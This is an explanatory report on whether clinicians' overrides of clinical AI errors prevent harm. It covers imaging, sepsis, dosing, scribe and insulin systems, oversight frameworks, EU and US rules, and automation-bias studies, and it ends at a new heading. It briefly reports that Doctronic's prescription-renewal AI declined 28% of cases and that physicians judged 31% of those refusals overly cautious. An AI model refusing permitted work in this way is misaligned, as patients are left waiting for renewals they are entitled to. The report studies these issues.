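# Human overrides of clinical AI errors: whether they prevent harm and how to measure it

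## Clinical AI, its errors and the ways a clinician can intervene

Clinical AI is software that uses a model fitted to past data, rather than hand-written rules, to produce a finding, score, recommendation, text or action used in patient care. Most of the products regulators have authorized so far read medical images. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed more than 1,300 AI products, nearly 80% of them imaging tools, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). Clinicians also use AI that is not on the list, because hospitals often build their own risk scores and primary care doctors often use general-purpose language models, and much of this software falls outside device regulation.

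All of this software makes mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a clinician who checks the output before it affects the patient. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such a check. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, describes the clinician's role as shifting "from decision-maker to AI reviewer", someone who accepts, rejects or revises the software's output. Besides permission to do this, a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time and a practical way to intervene, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*.

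An intervention is any act by a clinician that changes what follows from an AI output, such as rejecting it, editing it, stopping it or escalating the case to someone else. Which of these acts are available depends largely on the output's form.

### Five kinds of clinical AI

Image-reading AI tools mark or score scans. One was tested in MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of breast cancer screening with 106,000 women, whose final results came out in 2026. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious spots for them to look at. Several Swedish regions have since begun to use AI in routine screening. A typical error is a mark on harmless tissue, which the radiologist corrects by judging the spot benign and not recalling the woman for further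 tests. Such corrections can be difficult. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who sees a benign cyst on a thyroid ultrasound while an AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious. Overriding the tool means forgoing a biopsy, documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient. If the tool is right, the doctor has delayed a cancer diagnosis.

Risk alerts fire when a score calculated from the patient's record crosses a threshold. Many of them concern sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic says 731 hospitals were using in August 2025, computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each patient. The typical error is a false alarm, which the clinician corrects by assessing the patient and deciding against treatment for sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter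 Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset, and only 13% to 26% of flagged patients then developed sepsis. The proportion of false alarms is much higher when every score is counted separately instead of every patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found roughly 24 false alerts for each true one that way. In May 2026 the FDA cleared a competing sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, as CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reported.

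Treatment and dose recommenders propose what to do, usually as a number that the clinician can accept or change. InsightRX (2025) says its dosing software is in more than 1,000 hospitals. Recommenders are also commonly used for insulin. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one that Zhongshan Hospital adopted in December 2022. The clinician clicks on a window to see the proposed dose and can open a list of the ten explanation items that the system ranks as most critical. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a trial in which physicians widely accepted a similar system's advice, and its patients did about as well as those whose doses senior endocrinologists had set. A typical error would be recommending a full dose for a patient who has stopped eating, which the physician corrects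 by ordering less.

Language models draft text or answer questions. In hospitals and clinics, their most common forms are ambient scribes, which turn recorded visits into notes, and tools that draft replies to patients' messages. Their characteristic error is the hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in fact, such as a symptom in the note that the patient never mentioned. The clinician can correct this by deleting the statement before signing. Otherwise it stays in the record, where the next doctor has little reason to doubt it.

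Some systems act on the patient directly. Automated insulin delivery combines a continuous glucose monitor, a pump and an algorithm that calculates the dose (*The Pharmaceutical Industry's Future*). Not every such algorithm contains a learned model. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, places the products on a spectrum from adaptive decision support to delivery controlled by a neural network. Fully automated versions try to detect meals from glucose readings, and a false detection can trigger insulin that the patient does not need. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* warns that this may raise the risk of hypoglycemia, dangerously low blood sugar, unless the algorithm accounts for insulin already in the body. The way to correct the error is to suspend delivery, and often the patient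 or a parent has to do this with no clinician present.

Clinical AI is starting to act as well as recommend. Digital Health Insights describes UpDoc's FDA-cleared product for people with type 2 diabetes as an AI agent that can adjust medication doses and order laboratory tests between visits.

### Wrong outputs and missing ones

Each error above gives the clinician something to reject or stop, whether a mark, an alarm, a number, a sentence or a running pump. AI also fails by producing no output when it should. Patient safety research has long made this distinction for human error. AHRQ's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) separates acts of commission (doing something wrong) from acts of omission (failing to do the right thing). An AI omission leaves the clinician nothing to reject, so they have to start the right care unprompted.

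Omissions can be frequent. At the threshold that Wong and colleagues used, 40% of sepsis cases had no alert before onset. On the developer's advice, the study discarded first-hour scores for patients who had no blood count yet, so this figure excludes anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases with a timely alert there from 60% to about 42%.

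Results from mammography are more encouraging. The closest measure of omission there is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. The MASAI trial recorded 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 with standard reading by two radiologists. A screening program can evidently miss fewer cancers with AI support than with standard reading, even if the AI system misses some.

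Both numbers only approximate a count of AI errors. From here on, an AI error means an output or a missing output that experts would judge wrong on the information available at the time. Some interval cancers may have been invisible on the earlier mammogram, and some septic patients may have shown no warning signs in the record when the model computed its score. A false alarm may also be reasonable, such as an alert about a patient with a fever and a racing heart who never develops sepsis. Outcome data alone cannot distinguish these cases from errors, so someone has to review them individually.

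Omissions in drafted text are even harder to count. If a scribe leaves out an allergy that the patient mentioned in passing, the note still reads well, and the physician can check it only against memory. AHRQ is concerned that clinicians who rely on scribes may remember less about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves.

### Before, during and after

A clinician can approve an AI's output before it takes effect, monitor the system while it acts, or review its decisions afterwards. A pilot in Utah is due to move from approval to later review with the same software. The AI, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension and depression. It may not start new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*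 (2026) describes a plan with three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews every renewal soon after it has gone out, and in the third, clinicians review only a random sample.

Accounts of the plan differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the initial physician review at the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, while the state's letter includes no such limit. With a 10% sample, 90% of renewals would reach patients without physician review. About seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. In the first five months, Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. In the remaining cases they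 asked for more information, and a second physician then reviewed the file.

Of these arrangements, only approval can keep an error from reaching the patient. Review after the fact can still help that patient if there is time to act, for example when a pharmacist calls back someone who has collected the wrong pills but not yet taken them. Otherwise, it is mostly useful for finding faults that would recur.

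Someone monitoring an insulin pump can stop a delivery early, but the insulin already delivered stays in the body. Stopping the delivery also depends on what the device permits. *A heuristics matrix for evaluating the learnability of safety critical medical systems* examines a device on which the user suspends insulin by unlocking it, opening the main menu, finding the suspend option near the bottom and confirming. The device blocks the attempt if the blood glucose level has changed in the previous 12 minutes. A milder intervention is available with SmartAdjust, an algorithm that halts insulin by itself when it predicts low blood glucose. The user can switch on an activity setting that raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL and reduces delivery. But according to *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, the user cannot enter sugar just eaten to treat low blood glucose.

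How much these differences matter depends on the intervention window, the time after an AI error during which correcting it can still prevent the harm. The window may be days for a mistaken renewal of a blood pressure drug, but it is far shorter for an insulin overdose.

Software can also start the intervention. Utah requires Doctronic's AI to pass a case to a physician when it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians called 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Missed handovers are probably the harder problem, since such a rule does nothing for a difficult case that the software has classed as simple.

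### Two opposite uses of "override"

In hospital computing, "override" has for decades meant dismissing a warning. For example, a physician may keep a drug order after the software warns of an allergy. The word has a different meaning when software recommends a dose or marks a scan. The clinician is then checking the software's output, rather than the software checking the clinician's order, and overriding means rejecting what the software proposes.

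*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites dismissal rates above 90% for medication alerts and describes how dismissal becomes a habit, so that clinicians also overlook true warnings. The force of the alert makes a large difference. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, in one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, while simple reminders stopped 1%.

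Physicians may dismiss a warning without disagreeing with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and physicians overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Most of these overrides look more like postponements than refusals.

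From here on, "override" alone means an intervention in which the clinician does something other than what the AI output calls for, such as changing a recommended dose. Asking a colleague for a second opinion is an intervention but not yet an override. Dismissing an alert, the older sense of the word, is always called an "alert override". When a learned model raises the alert, dismissing it can also be an override, depending on what the clinician does next. A doctor who closes a sepsis alert but still orders the blood cultures has made an alert override but not an override, because the doctor followed the advice.

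### Harm, near misses and automation bias

Potential harm is the harm that reviewers judge would foreseeably follow if someone acted on an output. For example, an AI recommends 40 units of insulin for a patient who needs 4, and the reviewing pharmacists conclude that the dose could have caused a seizure. Utah's regulators use a measure of this kind. Doctronic rated the cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and every reported case fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

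Actual harm is injury that a patient suffers, as when the nurse gives the 40 units and the patient has the seizure. The usual term in patient safety is "adverse event", an injury due to medical care rather than to the underlying disease. AHRQ cautions that even trained reviewers tend to agree only moderately on whether one has occurred. According to the same Utah page, about three months into the pilot nobody had reported a serious safety incident. That statement covers only actual harm that someone noticed and reported.

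A near miss is an error that could have injured the patient but did not, as when the nurse questions the 40 units and the physician corrects the order. Definitions differ on whether the term also covers cases where the nurse gives the dose and the patient is unharmed by chance. AHRQ would call that a near miss, as would the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004), which includes errors that caused no harm because of chance, prevention or mitigation. The Military Health System's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023) reserves the term for events that never reached the patient and calls a harmless event that did reach the patient a "no-harm event". This report uses the broader definition and specifies whether the error reached the patient where that matters.

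Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might judge a shadow harmless but recall the patient anyway because the software marked it. AHRQ distinguishes this bias from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that is usually right. Complacency seems more likely to lead to an unnoticed omission. Experiments have measured how often clinicians follow bad advice, and regulators already assume that automation bias occurs. The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, sets out which decision-support tools are not regulated as medical devices. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm AGG, explains that tools for time-critical decisions are regulated. The FDA warns that clinicians are especially prone to over-rely on software when time is short.

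## Why the power to override does not by itself prevent harm

Hospitals that rely on clinicians to catch AI errors rarely spell out why this should work. The reasoning seems to need six premises:

1. A clinician sees every AI output before it takes effect.
2. When an output is wrong, something about it makes the clinician doubt it.
3. The clinician then judges correctly that it is wrong.
4. The clinician knows what to do instead.
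5. The clinician acts before the intervention window closes.
6. The correction causes no new harm.

If all six conditions held every time, no AI error would injure a patient. The power to override, meaning permission and a working override button, guarantees none of them. It helps only after a clinician has seen the output, doubted it, judged it wrong and thought of a better alternative.

### How each premise can fail

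Some hospitals use AI to sort head CT scans so that radiologists read suspected brain bleeds first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tool as a worked example, and its list of failures includes missed bleeds that falsely reassure staff. If the software misses a bleed, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue, and the radiologist might not open it for two hours. A clinician still sees the scan, as the hospital promised, but only after the error has delayed the diagnosis. Other products are designed to remove the clinician from most cases. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, an article by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes a tool from Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and takes them off radiologists' lists, while people audit a sample. The article names Oxipit as a client of the consultancy.

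Clinicians may not override a wrong output because nothing about it gives them reason to doubt it. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that performed well at its home hospital and failed at others. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, it had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor elsewhere would have seen an ordinary-looking pneumonia score and could have found the fault in a single case only by reading the X-ray independently, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

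A clinician who has doubts may still make the wrong decision. In the thyroid example from Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the endocrinologist knows that the AI tool's assessment differs from their own, but not which is right. Following the tool when it is wrong could lead to a needless biopsy.

A clinician who rejects a wrong output must also find the right replacement. For example, software might propose a full dose of an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys. A junior doctor recognizes that this is too much and halves it, but the patient needs only a quarter of the full dose. The override would be recorded as a success even though the patient received twice the right dose.

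Suppose an insulin pump wrongly detects a meal and delivers insulin for it. Gaube and colleagues list what a user can do in such a situation, from checking the glucose level with a fingerstick to switching off the automation, and note that users also have to weigh their own cognitive capacity at that moment. Low blood sugar causes confusion, so the longer the error goes uncorrected, the less able the user is to correct it.

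Suppose a nurse on a hospital ward spots the problem early and suspends the insulin pump, but nobody restarts it. By morning the patient has ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood from lack of insulin. The nurse was right about the error and acted quickly, but leaving the pump off harmed the patient.

### How the steps multiply

An error is neutralized only if every step succeeds, so the share of errors that clinicians neutralize is a product:

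share neutralized = P(seen) × P(doubted) × P(judged correctly) × P(better action known) × P(in time) × P(no new harm)

Each probability is conditional on the error having passed all the earlier steps. For example, P(in time) is the chance of acting in time, given that the clinician has already found a better action.

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10,000 recommendations, 200 of which contain errors that would each injure a patient if nobody intervened.

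| Step | Chance of success | Errors still on track to be neutralized |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 200 |
| Clinician sees the output before it takes effect | 0.95 | 190 |
| Clinician doubts it | 0.70 | 133 |
| Clinician judges correctly that it is wrong | 0.90 | 120 |
| Clinician knows the better action | 0.85 | 102 |
| Clinician acts in time | 0.90 | 92 |
| Correction causes no new harm | 0.90 | 82 |

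Although five of the six chances are 85% or higher, their product is about 41%, so about 118 of the 200 errors still end in harm. Even if clinicians doubted every wrong output they saw, the share of errors neutralized would rise only to 59%. To neutralize 90% of errors with six equally reliable steps, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

The result also depends on the last step an evaluator measures. A study that records only whether clinicians recognized the wrong outputs would report 60% here, because clinicians recognize 120 of the 200 errors. That is the correct recognition rate, but it overstates the harm prevented by almost half.

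Multiplying rates from separate studies can also give the wrong share of errors that clinicians catch and fix in time. Suppose that half of the 200 errors are obvious and half are subtle. Clinicians notice 95 of the obvious errors and 45 of the subtle ones, or 70% overall. They can fix 95% of the obvious errors they know about in time, but only 50% of the subtle ones. If staff were told about all 200 errors in a drill, they would fix 72.5% in time, and multiplying this by 70% gives 51%. The true share is 56%, because most of the errors that clinicians notice by themselves are obvious ones, which they are also more likely to fix in time. The estimate would be too high if the errors that are easiest to notice were also the most urgent.

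### Overrides of correct outputs

The product covers only outputs that were wrong. Clinicians also override outputs that were right, and these false overrides can injure patients whom the software would have served well. The full balance, compared with simply following the AI every time, is:

net harm prevented = (harmful errors × share neutralized) − (correct outputs × false override rate × chance that a false override does harm)

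In the invented example, suppose that the other 9,800 recommendations are all correct, that clinicians override 2% of them, and that a quarter of these false overrides injure someone. The clinicians then make 196 false overrides, which cause 49 injuries. Since they also prevent 82 injuries, the net gain is 33. The gain disappears if the false override rate rises to about 3.4%. This calculation treats all injuries as equally serious. A real one would need to weight them so that an unnecessary scan does not cancel out a missed stroke.

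The balance gets worse as the software improves. If a new model makes only 50 harmful errors in 10,000 recommendations and clinicians behave as before, their overrides prevent about 21 injuries and cause about 50. In practice, clinicians might trust the better model more and override it less, but then they would probably also catch fewer of its remaining errors.

Some evidence supports this concern. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, reports that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. One possible reason is that people overrode correct answers, but they may also have asked the software poor questions or ignored it. According to the commentary, such tests do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. They leave out much of what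 a doctor at the bedside can see and the software cannot.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Several groups have tried to specify the conditions oversight needs to work. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) give the shortest list, in the commentary that Duke Health summarizes. Of their four conditions, time and knowledge of the system mainly help clinicians notice and judge errors, while authority and a practical ability to intervene help them act on those errors. They do not list knowing the better treatment, perhaps because they assume a trained clinician does. They want hospitals to build these conditions into every stage from procurement to decommissioning, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance.

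Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the philosophy of moral responsibility. They argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
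- Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

An overseer lacks causal power when the only options are "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. In a hospital, a doctor might reject a sepsis alert after an automatic order has already sent the antibiotics to the ward. Self-control fails when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

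The six premises leave out the condition about intentions. A doctor with 60 AI-drafted replies to approve before going home may have the knowledge and authority to correct them but still approve them without checking. Gaube and colleagues describe the same problem in organizations, where productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

Sterz and colleagues describe what an overseer must be like, while Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by its result, a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. The difference matters for measurement because a hospital could satisfy every condition on the lists above and still not know whether its clinicians prevent any harm.

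A framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar in Germany divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires an overseer with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible under the circumstances. Feasibility depends partly on the effort involved and the risk of intervening wrongly.

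The head CT example shows how this would work in a radiology department. The radiologist compares the AI's marks and probability scores with the scan, the patient's history and earlier images. If the AI has raised a false alarm or missed a bleed, the radiologist decides whether the error endangers the patient, then changes the report. This real-time oversight protects one patient at a time. Senior radiologists and safety officers look for patterns across many cases, such as clusters of overrides or a sudden change in the number of alerts, and can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients or suspend it. Regulators and compliance officers check whether the hospital and the vendor meet their legal and contractual duties.

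An arrangement like this could catch faults such as the pneumonia algorithm's reliance on its home hospital, which no radiologist could detect from a single film. But it depends on radiologists overriding the tool's errors. If they accept the errors without noticing them, the safety officers see few overrides and may conclude that the tool is working well. The officers would need some independent check of the diagnoses to discover the errors.

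Gaube and colleagues also describe three goals for human oversight, from least to most demanding. The first is for humans to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, the second is to detect its errors, and the third, which they call synergy, is to intervene on wrong outputs while trusting right ones. Only synergy accounts for the harm that people cause by intervening, as does weighing correct overrides against false ones. The group filled in its template for head CT, automated insulin delivery, hiring and air traffic control to see whether it was workable, but did not test whether using it reduces harm.

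### Critics of the clinician in the loop

The critics think health systems will rarely meet such conditions. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argued early on that clinicians' vigilance is an unreliable defense and that better design should support it. More recent critics go further and question whether clinicians should be responsible for catching AI errors at all.

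Toro-Tobon and colleagues object mainly to the transfer of responsibility to doctors. In their view, the "clinician in the loop" is an idea borrowed from engineering that allows companies to deploy AI faster while making doctors the final guarantors of its safety. Doctors already work at the limits of their time and attention. This arrangement depends on their being able to look after patients and also reliably correct software whose reasoning they cannot inspect.

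Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that regulation leaves much of the governance of medical AI to individual clinicians, even though the FDA and national laboratories can test products centrally and hospitals can test them locally. According to Price, research shows that clinicians are poorly prepared for this work. Smaller and poorer hospitals rely on their clinicians the most because they cannot afford their own testing.

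Price also points out that the clinician may not be there. One of the main hopes for medical AI is to bring care to people who have no access to specialists. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price gives the example of a tool that does part of an ophthalmologist's work. If the tool is safe only when an ophthalmologist checks its answers, it has no value in a clinic without one.

*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article in The Lancet, gives three reasons why oversight fails. AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale, clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly, and a single reviewer will tend to miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. For example, if a tool performs badly for older women from one ethnic minority, a doctor might see only two such patients in a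 month and correctly override the tool both times, but may never learn that there is a pattern because two odd results look like chance. The article adds that in many low- and middle-income countries, oversight that assumes a clinician is always available is unrealistic and may even increase risk.

These critics largely agree on the problem, but Price's plan leads to fewer human checks on individual decisions, while Abulibdeh and colleagues want more human control over the system as a whole. In the short term, Price wants regulators to define narrow roles for clinicians. Checking a result for accuracy is a different job from explaining it kindly to a patient, and a hospital should decide which it wants. In the longer term, developers would test products with minimal clinician oversight, and experts would check random samples of their work. Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI to be one input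 to a clinical discussion, and they want affected communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems.

### Does a partial safeguard still help?

One reply to the critics is that a safeguard does not have to be perfect. In the invented example, clinicians stop 82 errors from injuring someone, so removing the clinicians' checks without replacing them would be reckless. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which human operators identified errors by automated systems, though they describe the research overall as mixed.

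This reply seems right if false overrides do not cancel the benefit, but it also assumes that the AI would be the same with or without the check. Suppose that a hospital would insist on a model with at most 200 harmful errors per 10,000 recommendations if nobody were checking, but accepts one with 350 because doctors check its recommendations. If doctors catch the same 41% of harmful errors, about 206 get through. Patients are then slightly worse off than with the better model and no check, even before counting false overrides.

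The critics suspect that hospitals and developers behave this way, but whether they do is an empirical question. Hardian Health describes the clinician in the loop as a "crutch" that lets manufacturers move risk from their products onto users. Sterz and colleagues report a related worry that oversight may merely legitimize imperfect systems. The example suggests setting the standard for the software's own accuracy before giving any credit for human review.

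### Who answers for the decision?

Another reply is that someone has to be accountable for what happens to a patient, and software cannot be. This may be a good reason to keep a clinician in charge even if the clinician catches few errors. A patient may reasonably want a person who can explain the decision, hear an objection and apologize for a mistake.

The power to override is not evidence that a clinician prevents harm, and naming someone as responsible does not make them so. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about overseeing drones, sets out the usual philosophical view that responsibility requires a causal link to the outcome and enough understanding of the situation. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants who had one. The study measured feelings about a drone, so its results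 may not carry over to a doctor with professional duties. But Sterz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by argument. They hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and that an effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A clinician with 20 seconds per output and no view of the underlying data falls short of these conditions. Gaube and colleagues warn that such overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers and organizations.

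Doctors may also face legal liability whether they override an AI tool or accept its output. According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the endocrinologist who overrides the thyroid tool could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Hardian Health argues that manufacturers often leave it unclear whether doctors may rely on an output or must first evaluate the patient independently. A doctor who acts on an AI error could then be liable for it. These are the views of doctors and a consultancy, not court rulings, and the consultancy has a commercial interest because it advises makers of medical AI.

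If doctors do face claims for either kind of mistake, they will probably lean toward the one that is easier to defend. In the thyroid case, that is an unnecessary biopsy, which usually does less harm than a missed cancer. Fear of a claim would also encourage doctors to order another test after an AI tool has called a scan normal. Liability may therefore make doctors more cautious without making their overrides more accurate.

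Abulibdeh and colleagues propose shifting liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools. Hardian Health suggests that manufacturers with strong enough evidence should say publicly that clinicians can rely on their products' outputs, and says that Skin Analytics has already done so. Either change would give the organizations that can improve the software a stronger reason to improve it.

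### What EU and US rules require

Neither the EU's rule on human oversight nor the FDA's guidance on decision support requires evidence that overrides prevent harm. Both mainly address what the clinician knows and can do.

The EU rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, and the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which developers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseers to:

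- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Most AI medical devices count as high-risk under the AI Act because EU device law requires an outside body to assess them. Industry associations lobby for medical devices to follow device law alone, but the negotiators of the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, did not agree to this, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices, including Article 14, to August 2, 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The earlier date was August 2, 2027.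 A separate proposal to revise device law could still limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers several of the six premises, including understanding the system, interpreting its output and being able to override or stop it. It also mentions automation bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still be subject to it. The article sets no minimum catch rate or time limit and does not require tests with planted errors. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. It has no equivalent requirement for an AI's reading of a scan or recommendation of a drug dose.

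The general requirement for effective oversight may be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address this requirement. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but would find it harder to confirm that a tired radiologist will use it at the right moment.

EU device law requires clinical evidence to support a device's safety, performance and benefit, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, an explainer of the official guidance on how the two laws fit together. Manufacturers must also document their usability engineering, according to Hogan Lovells' account of the same guidance. A trial of the AI and its users together could include the effect of overrides in its overall result, but it would not show whether the overrides helped, because a very accurate model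 could produce a good result despite poor overrides.

The US instead starts by deciding which software the FDA should regulate as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In its guidance of January 29, 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its required inputs, how it works and how well it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant unknowns about the patient, such as missing data.

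Under this criterion, the FDA regulates tools for time-critical decisions because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, it does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from data such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it is a device that remains under FDA oversight. The FDA thus accepts that one of the six premises often fails, and it regulates the software instead of relying on the clinician to review the output in time. However, it has not defined "time-critical", and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the definition as an open question.

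The safety of exempt software depends largely on the clinician's own review, but the FDA asks for little proof that this review works. Its recommendations are not binding and mostly concern the information that developers provide. The guidance mentions testing with users in a single sentence, which says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Such a test would check whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but they could pass it without ever having to reject a wrong one.

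## Noticing that the AI is wrong

To test how often clinicians notice wrong AI output, researchers plant errors in it and measure the catch rate, the share of those errors that clinicians stop or correct. Catch rates vary widely. Intensive care doctors in a simulated ward stopped 83% of unsafe drug doses, while primary care doctors caught only about a third of the faulty messages a language model had drafted for them. The kind of error and the setup of the task probably explain more of this gap than the doctors' ability does.

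### Wrong and missing marks on scans

Radiology studies often cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

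Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and for 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, since neighboring categories can lead to the same next step. Sánchez adds that the AI was wrong far more often than products in clinical use, and that the readings did not affect any patients.

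Other groups have since tested whether expertise protects readers from AI errors, and in two small studies it did so almost completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

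*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with sound ones (90.7%). The written format may have helped them because it listed the findings, so they needed knowledge to check the estimate but didn't have to search for evidence. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment had to find and judge the evidence in the image.

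Readers may find it harder to deal with a cancer that the AI fails to mark than with a false mark. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues) tested ten readers from the National Health Service (NHS) breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read the same 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the AI missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and marked a false one in another 14. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI (about ten of the 14 cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). Differences in skill cannot explain the drop, because the same people read the same images both times.

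The cancers that AI misses may also be hard for people to see. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined an arrangement in which the AI reads first and a radiologist second. The radiologists missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and in 32 of those 45 the AI had missed it too. A second reader is meant to catch the first reader's misses, which works poorly if both tend to miss the same cancers.

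### Wrong diagnoses and faulty messages

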